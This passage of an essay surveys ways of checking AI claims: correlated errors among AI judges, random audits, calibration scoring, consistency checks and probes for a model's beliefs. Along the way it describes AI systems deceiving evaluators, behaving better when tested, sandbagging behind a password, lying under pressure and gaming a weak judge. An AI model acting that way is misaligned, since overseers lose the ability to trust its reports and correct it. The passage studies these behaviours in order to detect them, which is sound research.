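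*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that this measure counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at questions that both models got wrong. On these, pairs drawn from 71 models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Again, the more accurate models agreed more, even when different companies had made them. Some of this agreement may only mean that certain wrong answers are tempting to people as well as to AI.

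The pattern holds in much newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, to judge which of two responses was better. On 400 pairs of responses the judges were right 92% of the time on average. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. To express this as a number of independent judges, Hossain and colleagues use the formula

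n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. For these three judges it gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. The figure describes how much separate information the panel provides, not how accurate its vote is. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine AI judges was worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, there would have been less than one such item.

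Stronger models share fewer errors in total than weaker ones, even though their errors are more correlated. Hossain and colleagues also tested five weaker models, which were right 66% of the time and had an error correlation of 0.20. From these averages, two of the weaker models would both be wrong on roughly 16% of the pairs, and two of the strong ones on about 5%. Readers therefore do better to ask a strong AI than a weak one, but they gain little by asking a second strong AI. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on markets for expert services, assumes that progress removes the errors peculiar to one AI faster than the errors that AIs share. If so, second opinions will become less and less useful. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, since good judges would all disagree with a wrong answer.

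One remedy is to mix strong and weak judges. When Hossain and colleagues added the five weaker models to a panel of six strong ones, the panel became equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9, and its majority-vote accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three strongest models on their own were still more accurate, at 93.3%.

To know how much weight to give a panel of AIs, people need to know how often its members are wrong, individually and together. *Pramana* (2026), a proposal for verifying the claims of AI agents, describes this difficulty as a regress. Measuring an AI judge's accuracy requires ground truth, but people use the judge because they don't have it, and a stronger judge would need testing too.

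### Correct papers and an overconfident conclusion

Shared errors cause another problem when people combine many pieces of research. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by AI agents, each with evidence that a new agent isn't scheming. Even if every paper is correct, including about its own uncertainty, the conclusion people draw from all ten can be far too confident.

Suppose a reader initially thinks the new agent is as likely to be scheming as not, and that each paper's result is three times as likely if the agent is not scheming. If the ten papers are independent, the odds against scheming are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, to 1. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how such agents behave, and the reader, having read them, still thinks there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong. If it is wrong, the papers are no evidence either way, and the chance of scheming is still 50%. The overall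 chance of scheming is therefore about 5%.

A reader who knows about the shared theory can make this correction. Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about shared assumptions that nobody has noticed, which become harder to find as the number of papers grows. The effects of these assumptions can also appear suddenly. If a new agent turns out to have an ability that many papers had ruled out, all of those papers fail at once.

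### Tests that people can no longer write

Developers usually measure an AI's ability with a *benchmark*, a set of questions to which people know the answers. In about five years, benchmarks in mathematics went from school arithmetic to research problems that take experts days. Marro and colleagues use the term "post-comprehension regime" for a situation in which this method stops working because at least one of the following is true:

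- People can't reliably write questions that are hard enough for the best AIs.
- People can't verify the reference answer, even if an AI proposes one.
- People can't evaluate a whole answer.
- People can't tell a hard question from one that is unclear or impossible.

One proposal is for AIs to write the questions and look for errors in each other's answers, while people decide only whether specific objections hold, such as whether a counterexample refutes one step of a proof. An answer counts as correct if people uphold none of the objections to it. To filter out impossible questions, the AI that writes a question must also give an answer that survives criticism.

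Marro and colleagues tried this with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, and the other seven tried to answer it, for a total of 2,464 attempts. The models ranked in close to the same order as they did on three mathematics competitions. A panel of AIs judged the objections, and when the panel wasn't unanimous, people with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decided. Marro and colleagues later asked each model to rule on the objections people had decided. GPT-3.5, by far the weakest at answering the questions, agreed with the people 93% of the time. This suggests that a judge can recognise a specific error in work it couldn't have produced.

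However, people ruled on only 61 objections in the main experiment. In 1,201 cases, an answer passed because the AI that had written the question did not object to it. No person checked those answers or the panel's unanimous verdicts, so this procedure will not reveal a mistake that the AIs share. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that future critics may refute an answer that current critics cannot.

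### Replies to the argument

Instead of reading all 400 pages or taking the AI's word, the pharmacist can ask which trial matters most and read its results. More generally, people can break a large claim into parts and check those. Bowkis and colleagues agree that this helps whenever the parts are easier to judge than the whole. But they point out that some parts, such as how relevant an experiment is, will still call for judgement, and that to put the parts back together, people have to know which of them are likely to be wrong together. They consider it an open question how well the method would work for safety research. Even after reading the trial, the pharmacist won't know whether the AI left out another one with a worse result.

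Reviewers can also practise on planted errors. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise in which one team uses an AI to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. They haven't reported any results, but the numerical example shows why such exercises could matter. Suppose someone plants 50 errors like those the trained AI makes. Reviewers find ten, so they learn that they catch only 20% and can estimate that there were about 100 real errors, of which they caught 20. If the planted errors are of the older, easier kind, reviewers will find 40 and still believe that they missed only five real errors. The exercise therefore works only if the people planting the errors know what kind of errors the AI makes.

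The argument is also much stronger in some fields than in others. Bowkis and colleagues make their case about research in which people can't safely learn from failure, and contrast it with physics. Marro and colleagues limit their method to fields where a wrong answer contains a specific error that someone can point to, such as mathematics and programming. If an AI claims that a bridge will carry 40 tonnes, engineers can test the claim by loading the bridge, without relying on reviewers' opinions of the design.

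Even where the argument works, it applies only to one reader at one time. If patients who take both drugs fall ill, doctors can find out that the AI was wrong to call the combination safe, even if they never learn whether it read the trials.

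## The view that the source can be tested when the claim cannot

On this view, people don't need to check each claim if they can measure how reliable its source is. The pharmacist can't check the AI's answer about her two drugs, but other people may have checked its answers about other drugs. If specialists investigated a few hundred of those answers and found them all correct, she has a reason to believe this one, whatever the AI says about its reading or its confidence. People trust thermometers for a similar reason. Few could explain how one works, but they know its readings have been right before.

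### How laymen choose between experts

Philosophers first made this argument about human experts. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argued that a layperson can rationally believe a claim without having the evidence for it, even evidence they might not understand, if they have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. His main example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team then measured 300,000 events to find the 47 it needed. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. If knowing the result required a person to have all the evidence for it, not even the authors would know it.

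Hardwig allows a layman to reject an expert's opinion if the expert has a stake in the matter, is lying or is protecting colleagues. He thinks such suspicions matter less among experts, who can test each other's arguments and will discover a colleague's bias. If an AI surpassed every human expert, no human could check it this way, so everyone would be in the layman's position.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objected to Hardwig's description of this kind of trust as blind. He listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between two experts who disagree:

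- the arguments they give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- assessments of their expertise by third parties, including degrees and other credentials
- signs of interest or bias
- their track records

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 criticism of this approach, accepts that novices have little hope of settling the question themselves. All five kinds of evidence also exist for AI systems, but some are weaker than they are for human experts.

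Arguments are weaker evidence when they come from an AI. Goldman thinks a novice can learn something from a debate in which one expert answers every objection and the other cannot, but he warns that a quick, smooth reply may only show good coaching. Language models are fluent on almost any subject, and Wen and colleagues found that training can make a model better at defending wrong answers.

Agreement among AIs is also weaker evidence, because they share many of their errors. Goldman proves that a disciple's agreement with an expert can add no evidence, even if he repeats her opinion only sometimes, provided he is as likely to follow her when she is wrong as when she is right.

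Benchmarks and outside evaluations serve as an AI's credentials, but people can infer less from an AI's exam result than from a person's. A doctor who passes her exams probably also has ordinary good sense, while an AI with the same marks may make mistakes that no doctor would. Interests matter for both people and AIs. Goldman cites a comparison of cancer drug studies in which 38% of those funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those funded by drug companies did. Readers can likewise ask who built an AI and who profits from its answers, although a bias from training may be harder to spot.

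Track records carry over best to AI. Goldman considers them perhaps the novice's best evidence, and uses an eclipse to show how a novice can judge them. In 2001 only an expert could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to look up and see. An astronomer who is repeatedly right about such things must know something that other people don't. Jurors can rarely look up an expert witness's record, but an evaluator can ask an AI thousands of questions in a day. Copies of a model are alike, so one hospital's experience with a model is evidence for another hospital that uses it. When the developer releases a new version, however, people have to build up at least part of the record again.

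### Auditing a random sample

Suppose the hospital's AI answers 20,000 questions in a year. The hospital picks 300 answers at random, and specialists spend as long as they need checking each one and find no errors. If the AI were wrong 1% of the time, the chance of drawing 300 correct answers would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and with a higher error rate it would be lower. The hospital can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%.

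If auditors find no errors in n randomly chosen claims, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or about 3/n. To get the bound down to one error in 1,000, auditors need to check about 3,000 claims and find no errors. The total number of claims hardly matters, so a sample of 300 gives almost the same bound for 20 million claims as for 20,000. That the sample can stay small is the strongest argument for audits when an AI produces far more than anyone can read.

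The bound applies only to the population the auditors sampled, which is this version of the AI answering the questions this hospital asked this year. It doesn't extend to another field or a later version. An error rate of 1% would still mean 200 wrong answers among the 20,000.

The bound also depends on what share of errors the auditors recognise. If they recognise only 20%, like the reviewers in the earlier example of training for approval, a clean audit shows only that errors they can recognise make up less than 1% of the answers. The true error rate could be as high as 5%.

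### Scoring stated probabilities

An AI can attach a probability to each answer, which gives auditors more to test. If 90% of the answers it calls 90% likely have turned out to be true, it is well calibrated at that level, and the pharmacist can treat "90%" like a reading on an instrument. This partly answers the argument that she relies on the AI's claims about itself. "I am 90% sure" is such a claim, but she can use it without knowing whether the AI has any inner state of confidence.

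Calibration alone is not enough. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling rainy days from dry ones. It is the average of

(p − Y)²

where p is the stated probability and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The forecaster who always announces 30% scores 0.21. Another forecaster says 50% on half of the days and 10% on the rest, and is calibrated at both levels. She scores 0.17.

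The score also gives a forecaster a reason to state the probability it believes. Suppose it believes that the probability is q but states p. By its own lights, it expects a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only (p − q)² depends on what the forecaster states, and it is smallest when p = q. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 if it states 70%, 0.25 if it states 90% and 0.30 if it states 100%. Some other plausible scores reward exaggeration. If evaluators used the plain distance between p and Y, the same forecaster would get its best expected score, 0.30, by stating 100%, compared with 0.42 for stating 70%.

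This result assumes that the forecaster cares only about its expected score. An AI with another aim might accept a slightly worse score to mislead people on one question that mattered to it.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, scored forecasts that GPT-5.1 made with the help of a news search. The questions came from prediction markets and public datasets, and all were released after the model's training data ended. The forecasts scored 0.152, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50% (lower is better). A forecast can't be scored until its outcome is known, so scoring alone can't assess forecasts about events years away.

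### Consistency checks

People can find some errors before the outcome is known. Suppose a system gives an event a 60% chance and its opposite 50%. Exactly one of the two will happen, so the true probabilities add up to 100%, and at least one of the system's figures must be wrong. If the system buys bets at these odds, a bettor can sell it one ticket for 60 cents that returns a dollar if the event happens, and another for 50 cents that returns a dollar if it doesn't. The bettor collects $1.10, pays out exactly one dollar whatever happens, and keeps 10 cents.

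In 2023 Fluri and colleagues turned this idea into a framework for evaluating superhuman models. They start with two conditions that people can verify. P is a condition on a set of questions, and Q is a condition on the answers, chosen so that whenever the questions satisfy P, the true answers must satisfy Q. A model f is consistent with respect to P and Q if, for all inputs,

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

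In the betting example, P is the condition that the two questions are opposites, and Q is the condition that their probabilities add up to 1. If the questions satisfy P but the model's answers don't satisfy Q, at least one answer is wrong. The verifier can detect this without knowing either true answer, but can't tell which answer is wrong.

Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Any amateur can see that rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. Across 200,000 such positions, the program's ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In another test, the program recommended a move for Black and put Black's chance of winning at 68%. After the move, its estimate fell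 to 0% because the move was a blunder that gave White a chance of checkmate.

Large failures were rare in random positions, but a targeted search for them found up to nine times more. When the program searched eight times as many positions before giving a rating, the failures fell only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

Fluri and colleagues then asked two language models to forecast real events. They measured each violation on a scale from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2. For opposite events, a violation was strong if the two probabilities added up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

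| What must hold | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise, or only fall, do so (the 100-metre record cannot get slower) | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

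Bayes' rule requires that the chance of A given B, times the chance of B, equal the chance of B given A, times the chance of A. GPT-4 did much better than the older model on the simpler checks but only slightly better on the Bayes' rule check. Both models sometimes gave different answers to the same question, but this randomness explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the rewording test.

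For the legal test, Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 real suspects and asked whether each should get bail. They also changed the records to make them clearly better or worse. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model refused bail on the original record but granted it when the record was worse. They also tested a smaller model that predicts whether a court will find a human rights violation. When they reworded the fact that this model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions changed. These inconsistencies show that something has gone wrong, even if nobody knows the right decision in any of the cases.

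*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the forecasting test to ten checks and measured each violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee from it. A check counted as failed if the inconsistency was at least as bad as giving an event a 60% chance and its opposite a 50% chance. By this standard, o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the check on opposites more than half the time.

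Newer models do better. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven recent models 1,590 questions with exactly known answers, and nearly all of the models passed the simple checks. He also used a harder check, which requires the overall probability of an event to equal the average of its probabilities under each possible explanation, weighted by how likely each explanation is. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent. Their average discrepancies amount to about two and three percentage points for probabilities near 50%.

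These questions were artificial, and the prompt contained the relevant records. On questions about real events, inconsistency can return when a system combines several models. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) gives an example in which separate estimates of each party's chance of winning the 2026 election for governor of New York add up to about 134%.

### Consistent and wrong

A system can pass consistency checks and still be wrong. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the checks on opposites and rewording. A more capable system could have a detailed and coherent picture of the world that is false.

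Comparing several systems doesn't remove this problem. Suppose two AIs answer 100 yes-or-no questions and disagree on 20. One of them must be wrong each time they disagree, so at least one AI has made ten or more mistakes. If they agree on all 100, they could both be right every time or both be wrong every time. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) develops alarms based on such disagreements, and for this reason compares the alarms to codes that detect only some of the errors in a message. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) states that without ground truth, people can establish only that answers are consistent, not that they are correct.

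Supporters can reply that consistency is still evidence of accuracy. Paleka and colleagues compared forecasters' inconsistency with their Brier scores on questions from forecasting websites and on questions generated from news articles. For one check on conditional probabilities, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.71 respectively, so the more consistent forecasters were usually more accurate. The check on opposites was a poor guide, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. All ten checks together gave 0.62 and 0.49. Scores on a general knowledge exam predicted accuracy almost as well, at 0.55 and 0.38, so some of the correlation probably exists only because better models are better at both tasks. A second measure of inconsistency gave higher correlations for the ten checks together, 0.85 and 0.66.

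The correlation may disappear once developers train for consistency. Paleka and colleagues built a program that adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove the bettor's profit. The program made the forecasts more consistent on the checks it used, but not reliably more accurate. When Yuan and colleagues had a language model with no special training reconcile the GPT-5.1 forecasts, the results were perfectly consistent, but the Brier score was 4% worse. A model that they trained partly on the outcomes of past events, and that also read the reasoning behind each forecast, removed 82–90% of the inconsistency and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%.

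Training on outcomes can also improve consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which rewarding a model for accurate forecasts reduced its consistency violations on a benchmark by Paleka and colleagues. Developers who want consistency to remain a useful test should therefore train on outcomes and keep the consistency checks out of training. As a further safeguard, Paleka and colleagues suggest having a second AI look for the checks a forecaster is most likely to fail. They expect that a system without a coherent picture of the world would struggle to pass many different checks. This is plausible, but people still need outcomes to learn whether the picture is true.

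### Claims that auditors cannot settle

Auditors can check only answers for which they can establish the truth, and those may be the easy ones. Suppose the hospital's specialists settle 240 of their 300 sampled answers and find no errors, but can't decide about the other 60, which are the kind for which people most need to rely on the AI. The specialists can report an error rate below about 1.2% for the kind of answer they can settle. But if the AI is wrong on 30% of the kind they can't settle, which makes up about a fifth of its output, its overall error rate is at least 6%.

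The simplest precaution is to report the 60 answers as unsettled rather than leave them out. The specialists can also sort the other 240 answers by how long each took to check. If the error rate is higher for answers that took a week than for those that took an hour, they should expect it to be higher still for the answers they couldn't settle. If the rate stays level, they have some reason to think the AI is as reliable on the harder questions, although the trend might not continue to the ones they couldn't settle.

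Auditors can sometimes find hard questions that will soon be answered. For example, a large trial comparing two drugs may be complete but unpublished. The AI can cover the question now, when no specialist could settle it, and the auditors can mark its answer when the results appear. This is the same test as Goldman's eclipse, on a shorter timescale. It shows whether the AI can be right about things that experts don't yet know, but it doesn't help with questions that will never have an answer. It also leaves open whether a good record on questions that resolve within months predicts accuracy on those that take decades.

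### Systems that expect a check

A system may also be more careful, or more honest, when it expects someone to check. Unlike a thermometer, an AI might recognize when a laboratory is testing it. Bowkis and colleagues' example of a file named "scheming_test.py" shows how easily an evaluator could reveal a test.

Random audits offer some protection, for the same reason that random questions do in an interactive proof. If auditors choose their sample only after the AI has given all 20,000 answers, the AI can't predict which 300 they will pick, so it can't answer only those carefully. The sample must also come from real work, because the AI might recognise specially written test questions.

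The AI may still be able to tell which answers nobody could ever settle, and a false answer to one of those would never be discovered. Random audits are also much better at finding common errors than rare ones. If 1% of the AI's answers are deliberately false, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one, but if only one of the 20,000 answers is false, the chance is 1.5%. The hospital can improve its odds by checking every answer that would do serious harm if it were false and sampling the rest. For the most dangerous claims, then, it can't rely on the AI's record alone and has to check the claims themselves.

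## The view that the model's own belief can be tested instead

An AI that lied only on questions nobody could settle would pass every audit that checked its answers against the facts. People who hold the fourth view want to catch such an AI by testing whether it believes what it says. They argue that this may become easier than finding out whether what it says is true. An AI's claims about itself would then be easier to verify than its claims about the world, reversing the current asymmetry.

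Because an AI is a computer program, its developers can study it in ways that nobody can study a human expert. They can record every number it computes while it answers, ask it the same question in a thousand different settings, and alter its workings to see what changes. If the AI believes its own ten-year forecast, whatever that belief consists of is in the developers' computers today, even though nobody can check the forecast for ten years. As AI gets more capable, its claims about the world become harder for people to check, but its beliefs won't necessarily become harder to find. A reliable test of belief would also remove one of the main reasons Evans and colleagues gave for preferring truthfulness to honesty as a standard.

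*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), a study published by the AI company Anthropic, describes a hypothetical "truth serum for AIs" that would make a model truthful to the best of its knowledge. Developers could release the honest version to users, question it about the original model's faults, or use its assessments to decide which answers to reward in training. The pharmacist still couldn't be certain that her two drugs were safe together, but she would know that the AI wasn't hiding a danger it knew about.

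### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem with the example of an imaginary AI that guards a diamond by controlling the machinery in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while a tampered camera still shows it in place.

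To predict that footage correctly, the predictor has to account for the tampering. In that sense it "knows" that the diamond is gone, although nothing in its output shows this. Christiano and colleagues want to train a *reporter*, an extra part that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They also think installing more cameras is sensible, but a capable enough AI might fool those too.

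The obvious way to train the reporter is to use simple cases in which people are sure what happened. For example, the vault could be operated by a weak AI whose attempts at tampering people would easily notice. But this training could produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the direct translator locates the diamond in that representation and reports whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* instead reports what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions.

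| What happens | What a person concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it in full view | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it and the camera hides the theft | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

People can confidently label only cases like those in the first two rows, where the two reporters give the same answers. The reporters therefore get the same scores in training, however many such cases people add. If the labellers sometimes make mistakes, training even favours the human simulator, because it copies those mistakes.

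The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of proposals from a contest on this problem, discusses a strategy that uses pairs of situations with identical footage. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. The human simulator must give the same answer in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. However, a reporter could earn that reward by varying its answers in a way unrelated to the diamond.

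### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find what a model believes without using any human labels. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, is now mainly of historical interest, but later methods have run into many of the same problems. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Burns and colleagues reasoned that few other things a model keeps track of would have this property, so they searched for something that did. The method has four steps:

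1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. Have the model read both versions, and record its *activations*, the numbers it computes as it reads.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". This removes most of the difference that comes from the word itself.
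4. Fit a *probe*, a simple formula that turns the activations for each version into a number between 0 and 1. The number p⁺ stands for the probability that "Yes" is the true answer, and p⁻ for the probability that "No" is.

To fit the probe, a computer adjusts it until the average of the following sum over all the questions is as small as possible:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The method needs both terms. The first penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises indecision, because it is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to 0.

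| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A probe could get a perfect score on the first term alone by outputting 0.5 for everything, and on the second alone by outputting 0 for everything. The sum of the two terms stays the same if p⁺ and p⁻ are swapped, so the method sorts answers into two groups without indicating which group is true. Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, though they also described a way to choose between the two without labels.

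On ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' direct answers. Probes trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. One model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% correct, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is weak evidence that the probe can find the right answer when falsehoods mislead a model, because correctly answered questions had a similar effect. The unfamiliar format may have caused the drop.

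Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that features other than knowledge can also minimize the two terms. For example, a probe could respond only to whether a question has an even number of words, setting p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 if it does and the reverse if it doesn't. Both terms are then zero for every question, which is a perfect score. The same is true for any other way of dividing the questions into two groups.

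The proof shows only that such probes can exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments to test whether the method finds them. In one, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones fell to 50%, and many of the probes instead sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. In another, they inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was favourable, which is much the same fault as the human simulator's. Farquhar and colleagues expect that later methods will also struggle to separate a model's knowledge from what some character would believe.

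### Probes for truth and deception since 2025

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of methods on the Llama 3.1 family of language models. Some methods used no labels, and others used labels only for easy questions. When a prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by over ten percentage points. On political statements, the task was to judge factual correctness, but nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. On a mix of maths problems and political opinions, which have no agreed answer, the methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the maths.

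In a more encouraging result, a probe trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger could tell malicious computer commands from safe ones. Its AUC was 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and 0.67 on one with 8 billion. AUC is the ranking score from the retina studies, for which guessing gives 0.5.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) shows another limit of methods that don't use human labels. Researchers claimed to prefer poems about the sun, then asked a model which of two poems was better without telling it about this preference. A method that looks for mutually consistent labels did no better than chance at picking the preferred poem, because the model's idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun.

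Probes can also pick out the answer that a situation calls for, or that a user expects, instead of the true one. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four. But they did poorly when the model was told to pretend to be dishonest, which made a false statement the expected one, and when it lied to please the user.

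*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes models that held a secret yes-or-no value and were supposed to misreport it in some situations. Probes trained only on cases that called for the truth had an average AUC of 0.376 in other situations, where a score below 0.5 means they usually ranked falsehoods above truths. In one version of the experiment, these probes scored close to zero, while probes trained on a mixture of truthful and deceptive cases scored 1.000. The truth was therefore still present in the activations, even in a model that answered falsely in every deceptive trial. This doesn't establish that the model believed or used it. Researchers also needed deceptive cases for which they already knew the truth to train the successful probes.

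### Asking the model, and training it to admit errors

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which scores honesty separately from accuracy, found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

Wang and colleagues compared methods for making models honest and for detecting their lies in five settings. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered multiple-choice questions correctly but chose a wrong option when users implied that they would use the answer for harm. In another, the researchers trained the model to solve maths problems badly unless the prompt contained a password. The methods could not use correct answers or examples of lies from these settings, because they are meant for claims that people can't check.

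The best method was to train the model on unrelated conversations in which it admits to deception. In one, an assistant posing as a mechanic confesses that it played down a brake fault. On average, this training raised the share of honest responses from 27% to 52%, and adding prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. These averages include two settings in which the model lied about its own instructions or goals. In the maths setting, the best combination recovered 58% of the performance that the password unlocked.

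Detecting lies proved harder to improve. When Wang and colleagues asked the models whether their own statements were true, the AUC was 0.82. A version trained for honesty reached 0.88, and probes did worse than asking. The best test of belief in this study therefore relied on the AI's own answers, which makes it hard to use as an independent check on what the AI says.

Training a specialised lie detector has not solved this. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) describes training models to recognise their own lies, using about 200,000 labelled examples from 12 settings. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 for types of lie in the training data, but was only 0.70–0.75 for other types. The detectors seem to have learned the surface features of each type, such as a denial of ability. Asking a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, simple questions gave an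 AUC of 0.98–0.99, although in some settings the transcript contained an instruction to lie, which makes the lie easy to spot.

OpenAI has tried rewarding models for admitting faults. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training in which a model does a task and then writes a confession, which is rewarded only for honesty. The confession doesn't affect the reward for the task, so the model loses nothing by admitting that it cheated. If a correct program has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a cheat has a 50% chance, training favours the cheat. But if a false confession also has a 50% chance of fooling the judge, and an honest one with evidence is accepted more often, training favours the honest confession.

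In one experiment, a model had to write sentences with a set number of words, and a weak AI judge that was bad at counting scored the results. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting task failures, but the model's confessions became almost perfectly accurate, even though the same judge scored them. Once a confession identifies a particular sentence, anyone can count its words, so an honest admission can make a claim about the world easier to check. Confessions were less reliable when the model had failed because it was confused. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may not confess to faults that nobody thought to ask about.

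### Sincere mistakes

Even a perfect test of belief would pass a false claim that the AI believes. Some errors are guesses that an honest AI would label as guesses. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on a set of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of them and got 75% wrong, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong. More than half of the answers the newer model gave were still wrong. Honesty about uncertainty would reduce such errors further, but it wouldn't remove those the model believes to be correct.

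Supporters can reply that honesty makes track records more informative because sincere mistakes, unlike lies, don't depend on whether the AI expects anyone to check. If the pharmacist knew that the AI was sincere, she could better judge its answer about her two drugs from its record on questions that specialists had settled. But mistakes may still be more common on harder questions, so she would have the same difficulty as auditors in using audited claims to judge unaudited ones.

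Training could also make the AI believe useful falsehoods, which Evans and colleagues call strategic delusion. Or the AI may have no belief to find. Burns and colleagues note that their method works only if the model can judge whether a statement is true and actually does so. An AI that has written a 400-page analysis step by step might never have formed a view on whether the whole analysis is right.

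### Testing a test of belief

Before relying on a probe, people need to test it on cases where they know what the model believes. For claims about the world, they usually infer this from the model's answers when it has no reason to lie. If it gives the right answer in a neutral setting and a wrong one under pressure, it probably still believed the right answer when it gave the wrong one. But people don't know the right answers to claims beyond human expertise, and Canavan and colleagues warn that a method might then fail without anyone noticing until the consequences were catastrophic.

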